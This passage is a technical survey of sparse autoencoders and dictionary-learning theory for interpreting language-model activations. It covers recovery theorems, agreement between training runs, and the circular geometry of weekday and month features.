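and decodes them as ŷ = Bz + b. W is an M-by-n matrix, b and c are vectors of learned offsets, σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and the columns of B are the estimated dictionary. The researcher chooses M without knowing the true number of columns, m. Training repeatedly takes a batch of activations, computes the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖², and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it.

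Two sparsity rules are common. In an L1 SAE, σ replaces negative entries with zero (the ReLU function), and λ weights the penalty on the sum of the codes. The penalty makes the codes too small. For a single column of length one with true coefficient a, minimising ½(a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

SAE training differs from the methods that theorists usually analyse in three ways.

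**An SAE's encoder applies one linear map and then σ**, without searching over supports. Suppose the encoder uses the true columns of an incoherent dictionary and every active coefficient is 1. Interference changes each reading by at most kμ/√n, so a threshold of 1/2 identifies every possible support if n > 4μ²k². A better linear map can't improve on this by much. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), any single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs nearly k² dimensions, while sparse optimisation can succeed with a number proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

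**SAE codes are usually non-negative.** With non-negative codes, an SAE needs two units with opposite columns to represent a true column whose coefficient can be positive or negative. Those two columns have inner product −1, so the learned dictionary has the maximum possible coherence. It also fails RIP at k = 2, because equal codes on the two columns cancel.

**The loss is not convex.** Reordering the units leaves the loss unchanged, but averaging the parameters of two orderings usually gives a much worse SAE. With a convex loss, the average could not be worse. Gradient descent may therefore stop at a poor solution.

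An SAE can miss the true dictionary because a different dictionary minimizes the loss, or because training doesn't reach the minimum. Better training can fix only the second problem. The earlier example of two columns that often appear together is a case of the first, because the wrong dictionary gives a smaller sum of absolute coefficients.

### Whether the true dictionary minimises the loss

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the minimum of the loss and does not analyse training. In its model, each coefficient is zero with probability S and otherwise positive, independently of the others, so the supports are random. The SAE uses ReLU, has no offsets, and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. The loss is the squared error, with no sparsity penalty.

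Cui and colleagues' first theorem covers dictionaries whose overlapping columns form opposite pairs or regular polygons, arrangements that earlier researchers had observed in small trained networks. For these dictionaries, the true columns minimise the loss if the SAE has at least m units, but the codes can still be wrong. For example, if the three arrows from the first section have coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this *feature vanishing*, and they use *feature shrinking* for codes that are too small but not all lost.

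Some of this loss is unavoidable. The three arrows sum to zero, so the coefficients 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same sample, and no method could tell the two cases apart. The encoder causes only the remaining change, from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0). The paper's example of shrinking has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with coefficients 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which are the sparsest coefficients that reproduce that sample exactly.

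The theorem also fails for the three arrows once the SAE has four units. Units along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reproduce every point in the plane exactly, while units along the arrows leave an error whenever two arrows are active together. In n dimensions, 2n units, one in each direction along each axis, give zero loss on any data. SAEs usually have more than 2n units, so minimizing this loss cannot identify a dictionary without a sparsity rule. A TopK rule with k below n excludes the axis solution, because a typical sample activates n of those units.

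Another of their theorems covers the limit in which S approaches 1, so that nearly every nonzero sample has one active column. If no two columns have a positive inner product, the true columns minimise the loss and the codes are exact, because the active column's reading equals its coefficient and ReLU sets the other readings, none of which is positive, to zero. However, at most 2n nonzero vectors in n dimensions can satisfy the inner-product condition. With n = 4,096, that allows at most 8,192 columns, a quarter of the 32,768 in the earlier examples.

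Cui and colleagues also claim that this minimum is unique when M = m, but their proof covers only a two-column case. The claim is false for the four axis directions in the plane, because four units rotated by 45 degrees reproduce the same data exactly. Those units need two codes per sample instead of one, so a sparsity penalty would rule them out.

#### The reweighted loss

Their remedy for shrinking and vanishing is to multiply the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight, which is smaller for coordinates that mix more columns. They compare the reconstruction loss with the error in the coefficients, which a researcher cannot observe. When the SAE has the true columns, the two differ by the average of

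rᵀ(AᵀA − I)r,

where r is the error in the coefficients. With a diagonal matrix Γ of weights, AᵀA becomes AᵀΓ²A, which may be closer to the identity. But this compares the losses only at the true dictionary. It doesn't show that the minimum of the weighted loss is any closer to that dictionary.

In simulations with 200 columns in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE estimated the coefficients more accurately than the unweighted one when the data were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, weighting raised an interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a unit to predict which texts activate that unit. The higher score is weak evidence of recovery, because Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored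 almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Training that provably finds the columns

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) analyse training itself and present what they believe is the first SAE training algorithm with a recovery guarantee. They first ask when the data determine the dictionary. They assume non-negative coefficients that are not too small on average, an incoherent dictionary, and at most k active columns, where k stays constant as m grows.

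An adversary can choose the supports, provided that no two columns appear together often. For every pair of columns i and j, the fraction of column i's samples that also contain column j must be far below 1/√m, which is about 0.55% for m = 32,768. At this size, uniformly random supports with k = 50 give a fraction of about 0.15%.

Under these conditions, the dictionary is unique up to small errors, even if the learner does not know m. A competing dictionary may split a true column into several columns, but some non-negative combination of these must point in nearly the same direction as the original. Low co-occurrence helps because the samples that contain column i have little else in common. Their average is a multiple of that column plus small amounts of many nearly perpendicular columns, whose sum is short.

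#### Controlling how often each unit activates

Group bias adaptation trains a sparse autoencoder by adjusting each unit's offset directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. It divides the units into groups with different target activation frequencies, by default ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. Gradient steps on the squared error update all the other parameters. Every 50 steps, the method lowers the offset of any unit that activates more often than its group's target and raises the offset of any unit that almost never activates.

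The recovery theorem covers a simpler version in which all units have the same fixed offset, a smooth function replaces ReLU, and the units' contributions to the output are vanishingly small. The dictionary's entries must be independent Gaussian variables, the supports must satisfy the same limit on co-occurrence, and no column can be much rarer than the most common one. If the SAE is wide enough, then with high probability over the random dictionary, each column has at least one unit closely aligned with it after a constant number of training steps.

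Because the outputs are so small, the reconstruction hardly affects the gradient and each unit learns independently. A unit with weights w effectively maximises the average of (w·y)φ(w·y + c), where φ is the smooth function and c is its offset. This resembles the older ICA methods that search for directions in which the data are far from Gaussian. A unit that happens to start tilted towards column i responds most strongly to samples containing that column. Each update moves w towards a weighted average of the samples that activate the unit, which tilts w further towards column i.

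For this to work, every column needs some unit that starts out sufficiently tilted towards it. If all active coefficients are equal, the number of units must be at least about

M ≈ m(1/p)ᵏ,

where p is the frequency at which units activate. With p = 0.01, that is a million units per column for k = 3 and 10⁶⁴ for k = 32. The theorem guarantees nothing about what the other units learn, so a user could not tell which units to trust.

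Chen and colleagues' simulations needed at most about three units per column. The outputs had normal size, so once one unit had learned a column, the reconstruction removed it from the remaining error, leaving little to push other units toward the same column. The theorem leaves out this interaction, which may explain much of the success of real SAEs. Recovery in the simulations fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m.

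They also trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Group bias adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and much better than L1. To measure consistency, they trained each SAE three times and counted how many of the most strongly or most selectively active units had a close match in both other runs. Group bias adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but less consistent than L1 in three of four comparisons. The exception was the top 0.05% of units by maximum activation, only about 33 units.

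### Agreement between training runs

We don't know the true dictionary of a language model, but we can train an SAE twice and compare the results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the columns. If two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the true dictionary. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs may have reached the same wrong minimum.

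Nelson and colleagues describe three obstacles and propose a change to address each one.

- **Opposite pairs of columns.** Non-negative codes lead SAEs to learn these pairs, which violate incoherence. The AbsTopK rule keeps the k codes with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one column can serve both signs.
- **Poorly separated columns.** They add a penalty that encourages RIP on the sets of columns that the SAE tends to use together. Checking every possible set would be intractable.
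- **A weak encoder.** They replace the single pass with five steps, each of which corrects the previous codes.

They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary in the plane has two perpendicular columns and two more columns between them. Either pair can represent any point in the plane with two coefficients, so two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while using completely different supports.

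Their main theorem gives conditions under which the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs converge to each other, up to order and sign, as ε, the bound on their reconstruction error, goes to zero. Both SAEs must reconstruct every input within this bound and satisfy RIP on the union of any two supports that occur. For every column, some pair of supports must share only that column, and any two columns must appear in some pair of non-overlapping supports, one column in each. For each support, the codes must vary in all k dimensions. The proof intersects the spans of supports, as in the uniqueness theorems of the previous section.

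These conditions concern the learned codes, so the theorem does not assume that a sparse hidden dictionary generated the data. But it doesn't show that training will achieve the required error. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak and replaced it. With the new assumption, the explicit bound on ε is below 10⁻³⁸⁰⁰ for 4,096 columns and k = 40, as in their experiments. The measured squared errors on Pythia-160M were around 0.15 to 0.18 for inputs of length one, so the theorem can't explain the agreement they measured.

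#### The measurements

The table gives their results for synthetic data with 4,096 random columns, for activations from Pythia-160M, and for the image model DINOv2. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched columns. Support overlap is the number of matched units active in both runs, divided by the number active in either. Each row after the first adds one change.

| SAE | Support overlap, synthetic | Squared error, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Support overlap, Pythia | Support overlap, DINOv2 |
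|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the RIP penalty | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

For Pythia, an overlap of 0.40 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of the 40 active units on a typical input. AbsTopK raises this to about 31, and the other two changes lower it again.

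On synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues kept the AbsTopK dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one column at a time and refits the coefficients after each addition. This raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91, so the one-pass encoder had caused most of the disagreement. On Pythia, however, matching pursuit lowered the overlap for every version of the SAE.

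The five-step encoder gives the lowest error on Pythia but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation. The same training works almost perfectly on the synthetic data, so the loss may be harder to minimise on real activations. But real activations may also lack an exact sparse dictionary, in which case many different dictionaries could fit them about equally well. Low agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Nelson and colleagues also suggest that their SAEs may be too small to represent the data.

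Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported lower agreement for a larger SAE. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. They also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones, which matches Chen and colleagues' results. The percentages are not directly comparable with Nelson and colleagues' average cosines, because a few poor matches affect an average differently from a count.

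Agreement also has little effect on some practical tests. All four versions in the table scored between 90.6% and 90.9% at detecting known concepts in Pythia's activations.

### Smoothed and semirandom data

Nobody appears to have proved a smoothed or semirandom guarantee for SAE training. The existing theorems make the following assumptions.

| Theorem | Supports | Dictionary | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
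| Cui and colleagues, general sparsity | Random and independent | Opposite pairs or regular polygons | Minimum of the loss, but false for some dictionaries |
| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | Random, almost always one column | No positive inner products | Minimum of the loss |
| Chen and colleagues, uniqueness | Arbitrary, with a strict limit on co-occurrence | Incoherent | What the data determine |
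| Chen and colleagues, training | The same, with similar frequencies for all columns | Random Gaussian | A simplified training method |
| Nelson and colleagues | Arbitrary, but varied enough to isolate each column | RIP on the supports that occur | Agreement between two accurate SAEs |

Chen and colleagues' training theorem comes closest to a smoothed guarantee, but it assumes an entirely random dictionary rather than a slightly perturbed one. In the earlier example, perturbing two identical columns with ρ = 0.01 makes their inner product about 0.9999. When only the first is active, with coefficient 1, an encoder that uses the true columns outputs 1 for the first and 0.9999 for the second. In 4,096 dimensions, one more active column typically changes the difference between these outputs by about 0.0002, which is often enough to reverse their order, so the encoder would often choose the wrong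 column even if training had found the dictionary exactly. A smoothed guarantee for accurate codes would need a better encoder.

In the semirandom model, the L1 loss can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. Suppose the adversary takes two perpendicular columns and always activates them together in the samples it controls. If β is small, nearly every sample that contains one of the columns also contains the other, so a dictionary that replaces them with their sum and difference has a smaller total penalty, as in the earlier example. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the samples exactly, so with a small λ the L1 loss is lower for the wrong one, and better optimisation cannot fix this. With random signs and a TopK rule that allows enough active units, both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss does not distinguish them. A semirandom guarantee would therefore need a different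 loss or a way to give the random samples more weight.

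## Whether language-model feature directions look perturbed or structured

The smoothed theorems hold for any starting dictionary, as long as independent noise is then added to every column. For a language model's feature directions to meet this condition, no group of columns can be exactly degenerate, such as two parallel columns or many columns crowded into a few dimensions. The columns' deviations from any such arrangement must also be independent of one another and spread over all n dimensions.

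If seven columns lie in one plane and the noise moves them only within that plane, their Khatri–Rao squares, the vectors Aᵢ⊗Aᵢ, span at most three dimensions, because a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has only three independent entries. If the noise also moves the columns in a third dimension, the limit rises to six, which is still too few for the seven squares to be linearly independent.

Trained networks could plausibly meet both parts. Training starts from random weights and takes each step on a random batch of text, so every feature direction should keep some random component. In 4,096 dimensions, almost all of a random vector lies outside any given plane, and an exact coincidence among columns would be very unlikely. But the random components do not necessarily last, because many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so any part of the starting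 weights that the data do not reinforce fades. The data also push related concepts in related directions, and the resulting deviations are not independent.

### Weekdays and months in a circle

The best-known evidence of structure concerns calendar words. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the decoder columns of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, to find columns that together represent one concept. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results along their main directions of variation. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an automatic score for shapes that do not break up into simpler features.

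The circle can also affect a model's answers. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. If correct answers depend on the circle, training would tend to restore it whenever noise disturbed it.

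It is less clear that language models need these circles to compute with cyclic concepts. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent such concepts as a circle without using the circle for the computation.

### What a circle does to Khatri–Rao products

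Suppose the seven weekday columns have unit length and are equally spaced in a plane through the origin. The calculations below use only the earlier rule that raising every entry of the Gram matrix to the p-th power gives the Gram matrix of the p-th Khatri–Rao power. They are not from Engels and colleagues.

The directions for two weekdays j steps apart have inner product cos(2πj/7). The p-th power of this cosine is a sum of p + 1 waves, which complete p, p − 2, …, −p turns over the week. For p up to 6, each wave contributes one dimension, so the p-th powers of the columns have rank p + 1. The squares therefore have rank 3, and the sixth powers are the first to be linearly independent, with a least singular value of √(7/64), or about 0.33. Flattening therefore needs a tensor of order 13, with two groups of six indices and one more. Kruskal's condition requires the same order for seven columns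 in a plane. With n = 4,096, such a tensor has about 10⁴⁷ entries.

Twelve equally spaced months are a worse case because January and July point in opposite directions, as do the other five pairs of months half a year apart. The tensor powers of two opposite vectors are either equal or opposite, so no power makes them linearly independent. At best, a learner could treat each pair as one column with a coefficient of either sign, and recover six lines instead of twelve directions.

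If each weekday column receives a ρ-perturbation in a high dimension, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the plane. They therefore add about ρ² to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and hardly change the other entries. Squaring the entries makes the diagonal increase about 2ρ², so the least singular value of the Khatri–Rao squares rises from zero to about √2·ρ, which is 0.014 at ρ = 0.01. A fifth-order tensor is then enough in principle, but the learner may need around 5,000 times as many samples as for a well-conditioned dictionary.

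The plane is a simplification. Engels and colleagues found the circles in the second and third principal components. The first is an "intensity" direction shared by all members of a group, so they suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. If the shared direction accounts for half of each column's squared length, the weekday squares have rank 5, the cubes are already independent, and opposite months are no longer parallel. The table gives the smallest singular value in each case, where zero means the columns are dependent.

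| Arrangement | Squares (order 5) | Cubes (order 7) | Sixth powers (order 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays in a plane | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Weekdays on the cone | 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Weekdays in a plane, perturbed with ρ = 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.33 |
| Months in a plane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Months on the cone | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Months in a plane, perturbed with ρ = 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

These columns cause a different problem for the semirandom model, which requires an incoherent dictionary. Weekdays three steps apart in the plane have an inner product of −0.90, and neighbouring weekdays on the cone have an inner product of 0.81. In either case, incoherence no longer guarantees that even three active columns are linearly independent. A small perturbation hardly changes these inner products, so it cannot make the dictionary incoherent.

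#### Why a plotted circle is not enough

Columns can form a circle in a plot of their top two principal components without lying in a plane or on a cone. These components are the directions in which the columns vary most, but the columns may vary almost as much in other directions. For example, seven columns of length one form a perfect circle in this plot if any two columns j steps apart have inner product 0.1·cos(2πj/7). The top two components account for only 36% of the total squared length, and the least singular value is 0.95. The columns are nearly perpendicular, and no algorithm in the earlier sections would have trouble with them.

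So we need to know how much of each column lies outside the plot, which counting dimensions does not tell us. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for each weekday and found that the seven averages span six dimensions around their common centre. But any seven points span at most six dimensions around their centre, and sampling noise alone would make them span all six.

### How training arranges directions

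Small trained networks suggest why degenerate arrangements might occur. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard toy model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses a vector x of m sparse features into n dimensions as y = Ax and rebuilds it as ReLU(AᵀAx + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error. The columns of A are the true dictionary, so researchers can inspect it directly.

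These networks often place two features in opposite directions. When only one is active, the other gets a negative reading, which ReLU sets to zero, so the pair can share a dimension without error unless both are active at once. Another example from Bereska and colleagues has five features in two dimensions. If the five directions are equally spaced, their squares have rank 3, and the fourth powers are the first to be linearly independent. The toy model thus produces both arrangements found in the weekday and month calculations, although its data contain no calendar information.

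Crowding more features into a network can make its directions look less structured. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained toy models with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features. With 160 features, each active 1% of the time, the features no longer formed pairs, and each overlapped slightly with many others. Bal measures this overlap by comparing the length of a feature's column with its inner products with all the columns. Corrected for length, the reported value implies that the squared cosines between one column and all 160, including itself, add up to about 9, almost the same total as for independent random directions. This measure cannot rule out hidden structure, but it shows no sign of the pairs that appear when features are less crowded.

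#### Correlated words

The features in the toy model are active independently, unlike words in text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with real words. Each sample is a list of zeros and ones that records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training set has about 1.6 million passages. An autoencoder of the same form as the toy model compresses each list, and every word has a known column.

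With 1,000 dimensions, the columns for the months formed a circle in calendar order. The circle comes from co-occurrence, as January appears with February and December more often than with August. The months formed the same circle when Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis directly to the word lists. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with.

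In this arrangement, overlap between related words can improve the reconstruction. If "December" is in a passage, its column adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is often there too. Weight decay, which erases the random starting weights, also favours shared directions because they need less total weight. To give each of m features its own full-length direction, a network needs columns whose squared lengths add up to about m. If the words vary mostly within n dimensions, projecting onto those dimensions needs a total of only n.

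In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve artificial features with month-like correlations and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs. The columns became perpendicular only at twelve dimensions, when each feature could have its own dimension and the dictionary was no longer overcomplete.

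Among real words, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular as the network grew wider, while it still had far fewer dimensions than words, but those for the first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement at greater widths. Common concepts in a large language model may therefore have well-separated columns even though the whole dictionary is overcomplete, while columns for rarer concepts remain crowded. These autoencoders are much simpler than language models, and Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each arrangement occurs.

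Prieto and colleagues also describe circles that correlations cannot explain. A small network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranged the numbers in circles, and one trained on the relative positions of 1,000 American cities learned a map, although no pair of inputs occurred more than once. They call such features *value-coding*. The map consists of two directions, one for each coordinate, and every city has some value on both. Two dictionary columns therefore describe the map better than 1,000 badly arranged ones, but their coefficients are rarely zero, so this description is not a sparse dictionary either.

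#### Deviations that follow a pattern

The circles also persist when parts of the data change. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to a symmetry in text: how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings, the vectors a simple model learns for each word. At moderate embedding dimension, the geometry survives even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a common cause, since the months' relations to all other words also follow the seasons.

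*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the result to other symmetries. For months, the theory predicts waves around the year. A wave with one cycle per year produces a circle, and adding a wave with two cycles per year produces a saddle-shaped curve that researchers call a "Pringle". Prieto and colleagues saw something similar in their month columns, which rise and fall along a third component. All twelve columns deviate from the plane in a shared pattern, whereas the smoothed model requires each column to deviate independently.

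A shared pattern can be as useful as independent noise or much less useful. Suppose the columns lie on a circle and the second wave has length 0.1. For seven weekdays, the tensor squares become linearly independent, with a least singular value of 0.19, compared with 0.14 for independent noise of the same length. For twelve months, the squares have rank 9, whereas independent noise would again give them a least singular value of 0.14. Even the cubes for the months have a least singular value of only about 0.002. So the size of the deviations alone doesn't predict whether the smoothed algorithms would work.

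### Seven columns or a continuous ring

All these calculations assume that each weekday has one column. If activations filled the whole ring, with Monday evening lying between Monday and Tuesday, no list of seven columns would describe them. For such cases, Engels and colleagues propose modeling an activation as a sum of low-dimensional features, each with its own small subspace instead of a single direction. A learner might then be able to recover the subspace, but the subspace might have no preferred columns.

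Engels and colleagues reported some evidence for a continuous ring. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" or "very late" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous or the next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this effect in Llama-3.1-8B but found it small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

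They also tested whether the position on the ring affects the model's predicted time. For a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction off the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model seems to store the time of day outside the ring.

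Activations from ordinary text fit a dictionary with one column per weekday fairly well. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. Each context shifted all seven activations by roughly the same vector, and the arrangement of the days stayed much the same. The equation y = Ax predicts this, because changing the weekday swaps one active column and leaves the others unchanged. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the scatter around each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring.

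Similarly, when a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activation usually stayed near one day's direction but moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. This looks more like a smaller coefficient on one column than a point between two columns. But for neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close to separate cleanly.

The case for discrete columns is therefore good for weekdays, but weekdays are a favourable example because there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Even if the columns are discrete, their arrangement is still a problem, because the weekdays lie in a plane and their squares have rank 3 even though the angles between neighbouring days are unequal.

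### A direct test

We can check whether the smoothed algorithms could use a given dictionary without knowing how its columns arose. The proofs use the perturbation only to make certain matrices well conditioned, and we can compute the conditioning of those matrices directly. To test this for the flattening of a fifth-order tensor, we scale every column to length one, square each entry of the Gram matrix, and find the smallest eigenvalue of the result.

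For 32,768 columns, the matrix takes about 4.3 gigabytes, so a single large machine can run the test without forming the Khatri–Rao product. A random dictionary of this size in 4,096 dimensions would have a least eigenvalue of about 0.88. If the columns for the seven weekdays lay exactly in a plane, the least eigenvalue would be zero, however well separated the other 32,761 columns were.

When the least eigenvalue is low, the largest entries of its eigenvector show which columns are responsible. Repeating the test with cubes instead of squares helps to identify the cause. The least eigenvalue rises from 0 to 0.11 for weekdays on the cone, but barely rises for two nearly identical columns. The weekday dictionary needs a higher-order tensor, while the one with nearly identical columns needs more samples. Counting the small eigenvalues would also be useful, since one duplicated pair would harm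 a user less than thousands of crowded groups.

Gupta and colleagues computed the average activation for each weekday and published their code, but they do not report this eigenvalue. Shi and colleagues' survey describes a related measure, *feature capacity*. For columns of length one, a column's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its row in the same squared matrix. It equals 1 for a column perpendicular to all the others and 1/2 for each member of an isolated opposite pair. But a row sum can fail to show that a column belongs to a dependent group. The squared cosines between one weekday and all seven, including itself, add up to 3.5 in the plane, and a column that overlaps slightly with thousands of others can have the same total without belonging to any such group.

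*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives less direct evidence that the columns overlap. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, the cosine between a unit's encoder and decoder directions averaged 0.57. If all the columns were perpendicular, the best direction for detecting a feature would be its own column, and the cosine would be 1. The cosine tended to be lower for units whose decoder columns had close neighbours. These results indicate that the columns overlap, but this is expected of any overcomplete dictionary.

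#### The columns are only estimates

The test is circular when we apply it to an SAE, because it measures the learned columns and the smoothed theorems concern the hidden ones. An SAE can create a degenerate arrangement that the language model doesn't have, or hide one that it does have.

An SAE with more columns than it needs may split one feature into several similar columns. Engels and colleagues' search relies on this splitting. They argue that an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty will cover a two-dimensional feature with many columns, because representing each point with one nearby column incurs a smaller penalty than representing every point with the same two columns. These columns have high cosine similarity, so grouping columns by similarity can find the circle. They would also make the least eigenvalue very low, even if the language model used only two well-separated directions.

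An SAE with too few columns blends features. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyses this case in a simplified model, where at least one learned column must represent two or more features and its best direction is a compromise between theirs. An SAE could therefore merge two crowded features into one column, and the test would show no problem.

An SAE can also lose one member of a pair of opposite features. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model with known feature directions and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching column that never activated when the feature was present. Bal traces these failures to opposite pairs. A single column can match both members when we ignore the sign, but with non-negative codes it activates for only one of them. Bal also tested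 a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, and only seven had a good match. A few decoder columns were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that those concepts had no columns of their own.

Even a high eigenvalue may reflect the SAE's random initialization more than the arrangement of directions in the language model. SAE training starts from random decoder columns, which pass the test easily, and an SAE can score well on common evaluations even if those columns barely change during training.

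Researchers can avoid part of this problem by estimating directions without an SAE. Gupta and colleagues' method of swapping one word in a fixed context isolates the differences between weekdays, and it could provide columns for the test. But any direction that all weekdays share cancels in these differences, so researchers cannot use this method alone to distinguish a plane from a cone. They could calibrate the test on Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, whose true columns are known and have realistic correlations. They could then train an SAE on the autoencoders' compressed data and compare the least eigenvalues of the true and learned dictionaries to see how much of the apparent structure the SAE adds or removes.

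## Whether language-model features co-occur as the theorems require

A dictionary with well-separated columns can still be impossible to learn if some of its columns always appear together. The semirandom model restricts co-occurrence the least, since an adversary chooses nearly all the supports. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that a polynomial-time algorithm recovers an incoherent dictionary in this model from a number of samples polynomial in n, m, the sparsity k and 1/β, where β is the share of samples with random supports. The algorithm takes weighted averages of the samples to get candidate directions, and keeps those that pass the inner-product test from their identifiability proof. The theorem limits k and requires both coefficients that are symmetric about zero and a share β of samples with random supports. Language models probably violate all three conditions, and the violation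 of the last is the hardest to fix.

### Sparsity and signs

The limit on k is √n divided by powers of μ, log m and σm/n, where σ is the largest singular value of A. With n = 4,096 and m = 65,536 columns, √n is 64 and σ is at least √(m/n) = 4, so σm/n is also at least 64. The informal statement of the theorem doesn't specify the powers, but if this factor enters with power 1, it cancels √n and the limit allows at most one active column.

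Researchers usually train SAEs with more active units than that. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses an SAE that keeps 64 of 82,944 units. A public SAE for Pythia-160M keeps 32 of 32,768, while √n for that model is about 28. These numbers are chosen settings, not measurements of how many features are active. The true number may be higher, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that most commonly used SAEs keep too few units.

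A dictionary can still be learnable above the limit. When all the supports are random, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm works for k up to about n^(2/3), ignoring similar factors, which is 256 at n = 4,096. Their identifiability theorems allow larger k but don't provide a fast algorithm.

The theorem also assumes that each coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, whereas most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients. That restriction seems natural for concepts, because a text can be more or less French, but it's unclear what a negative amount of French would be.

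Subtracting one activation from another doesn't fix this, because the signs of the resulting coefficients are not independent. Each coefficient of y − y′ is symmetric about zero, since either sample could have come first, but the columns active only in y all have positive coefficients and those active only in y′ all have negative ones. As a result, unwanted terms don't average to zero, and common columns contribute to every average the learner computes.

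### Random supports and real text

The supports in the random share of the samples do not have to be uniformly random. Each column must be active with probability about k/m, and with probability at most τk/m given that a few other columns are active, where τ is about 1 for uniformly random supports. With m = 65,536 columns and k = 100 active, k/m is about 0.0015. If one feature is active whenever another is, the conditional probability is 1, so τ would have to be at least 655.

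Only a share β of the tokens has to satisfy this condition, and β can be tiny. But β must be zero if even one feature never appears without another. For example, if a model has one feature for the word "short" and another for words that start with S, the first never appears without the second. If a share β of the samples had random supports, the first would appear without the second in at least about βk/m of all samples.

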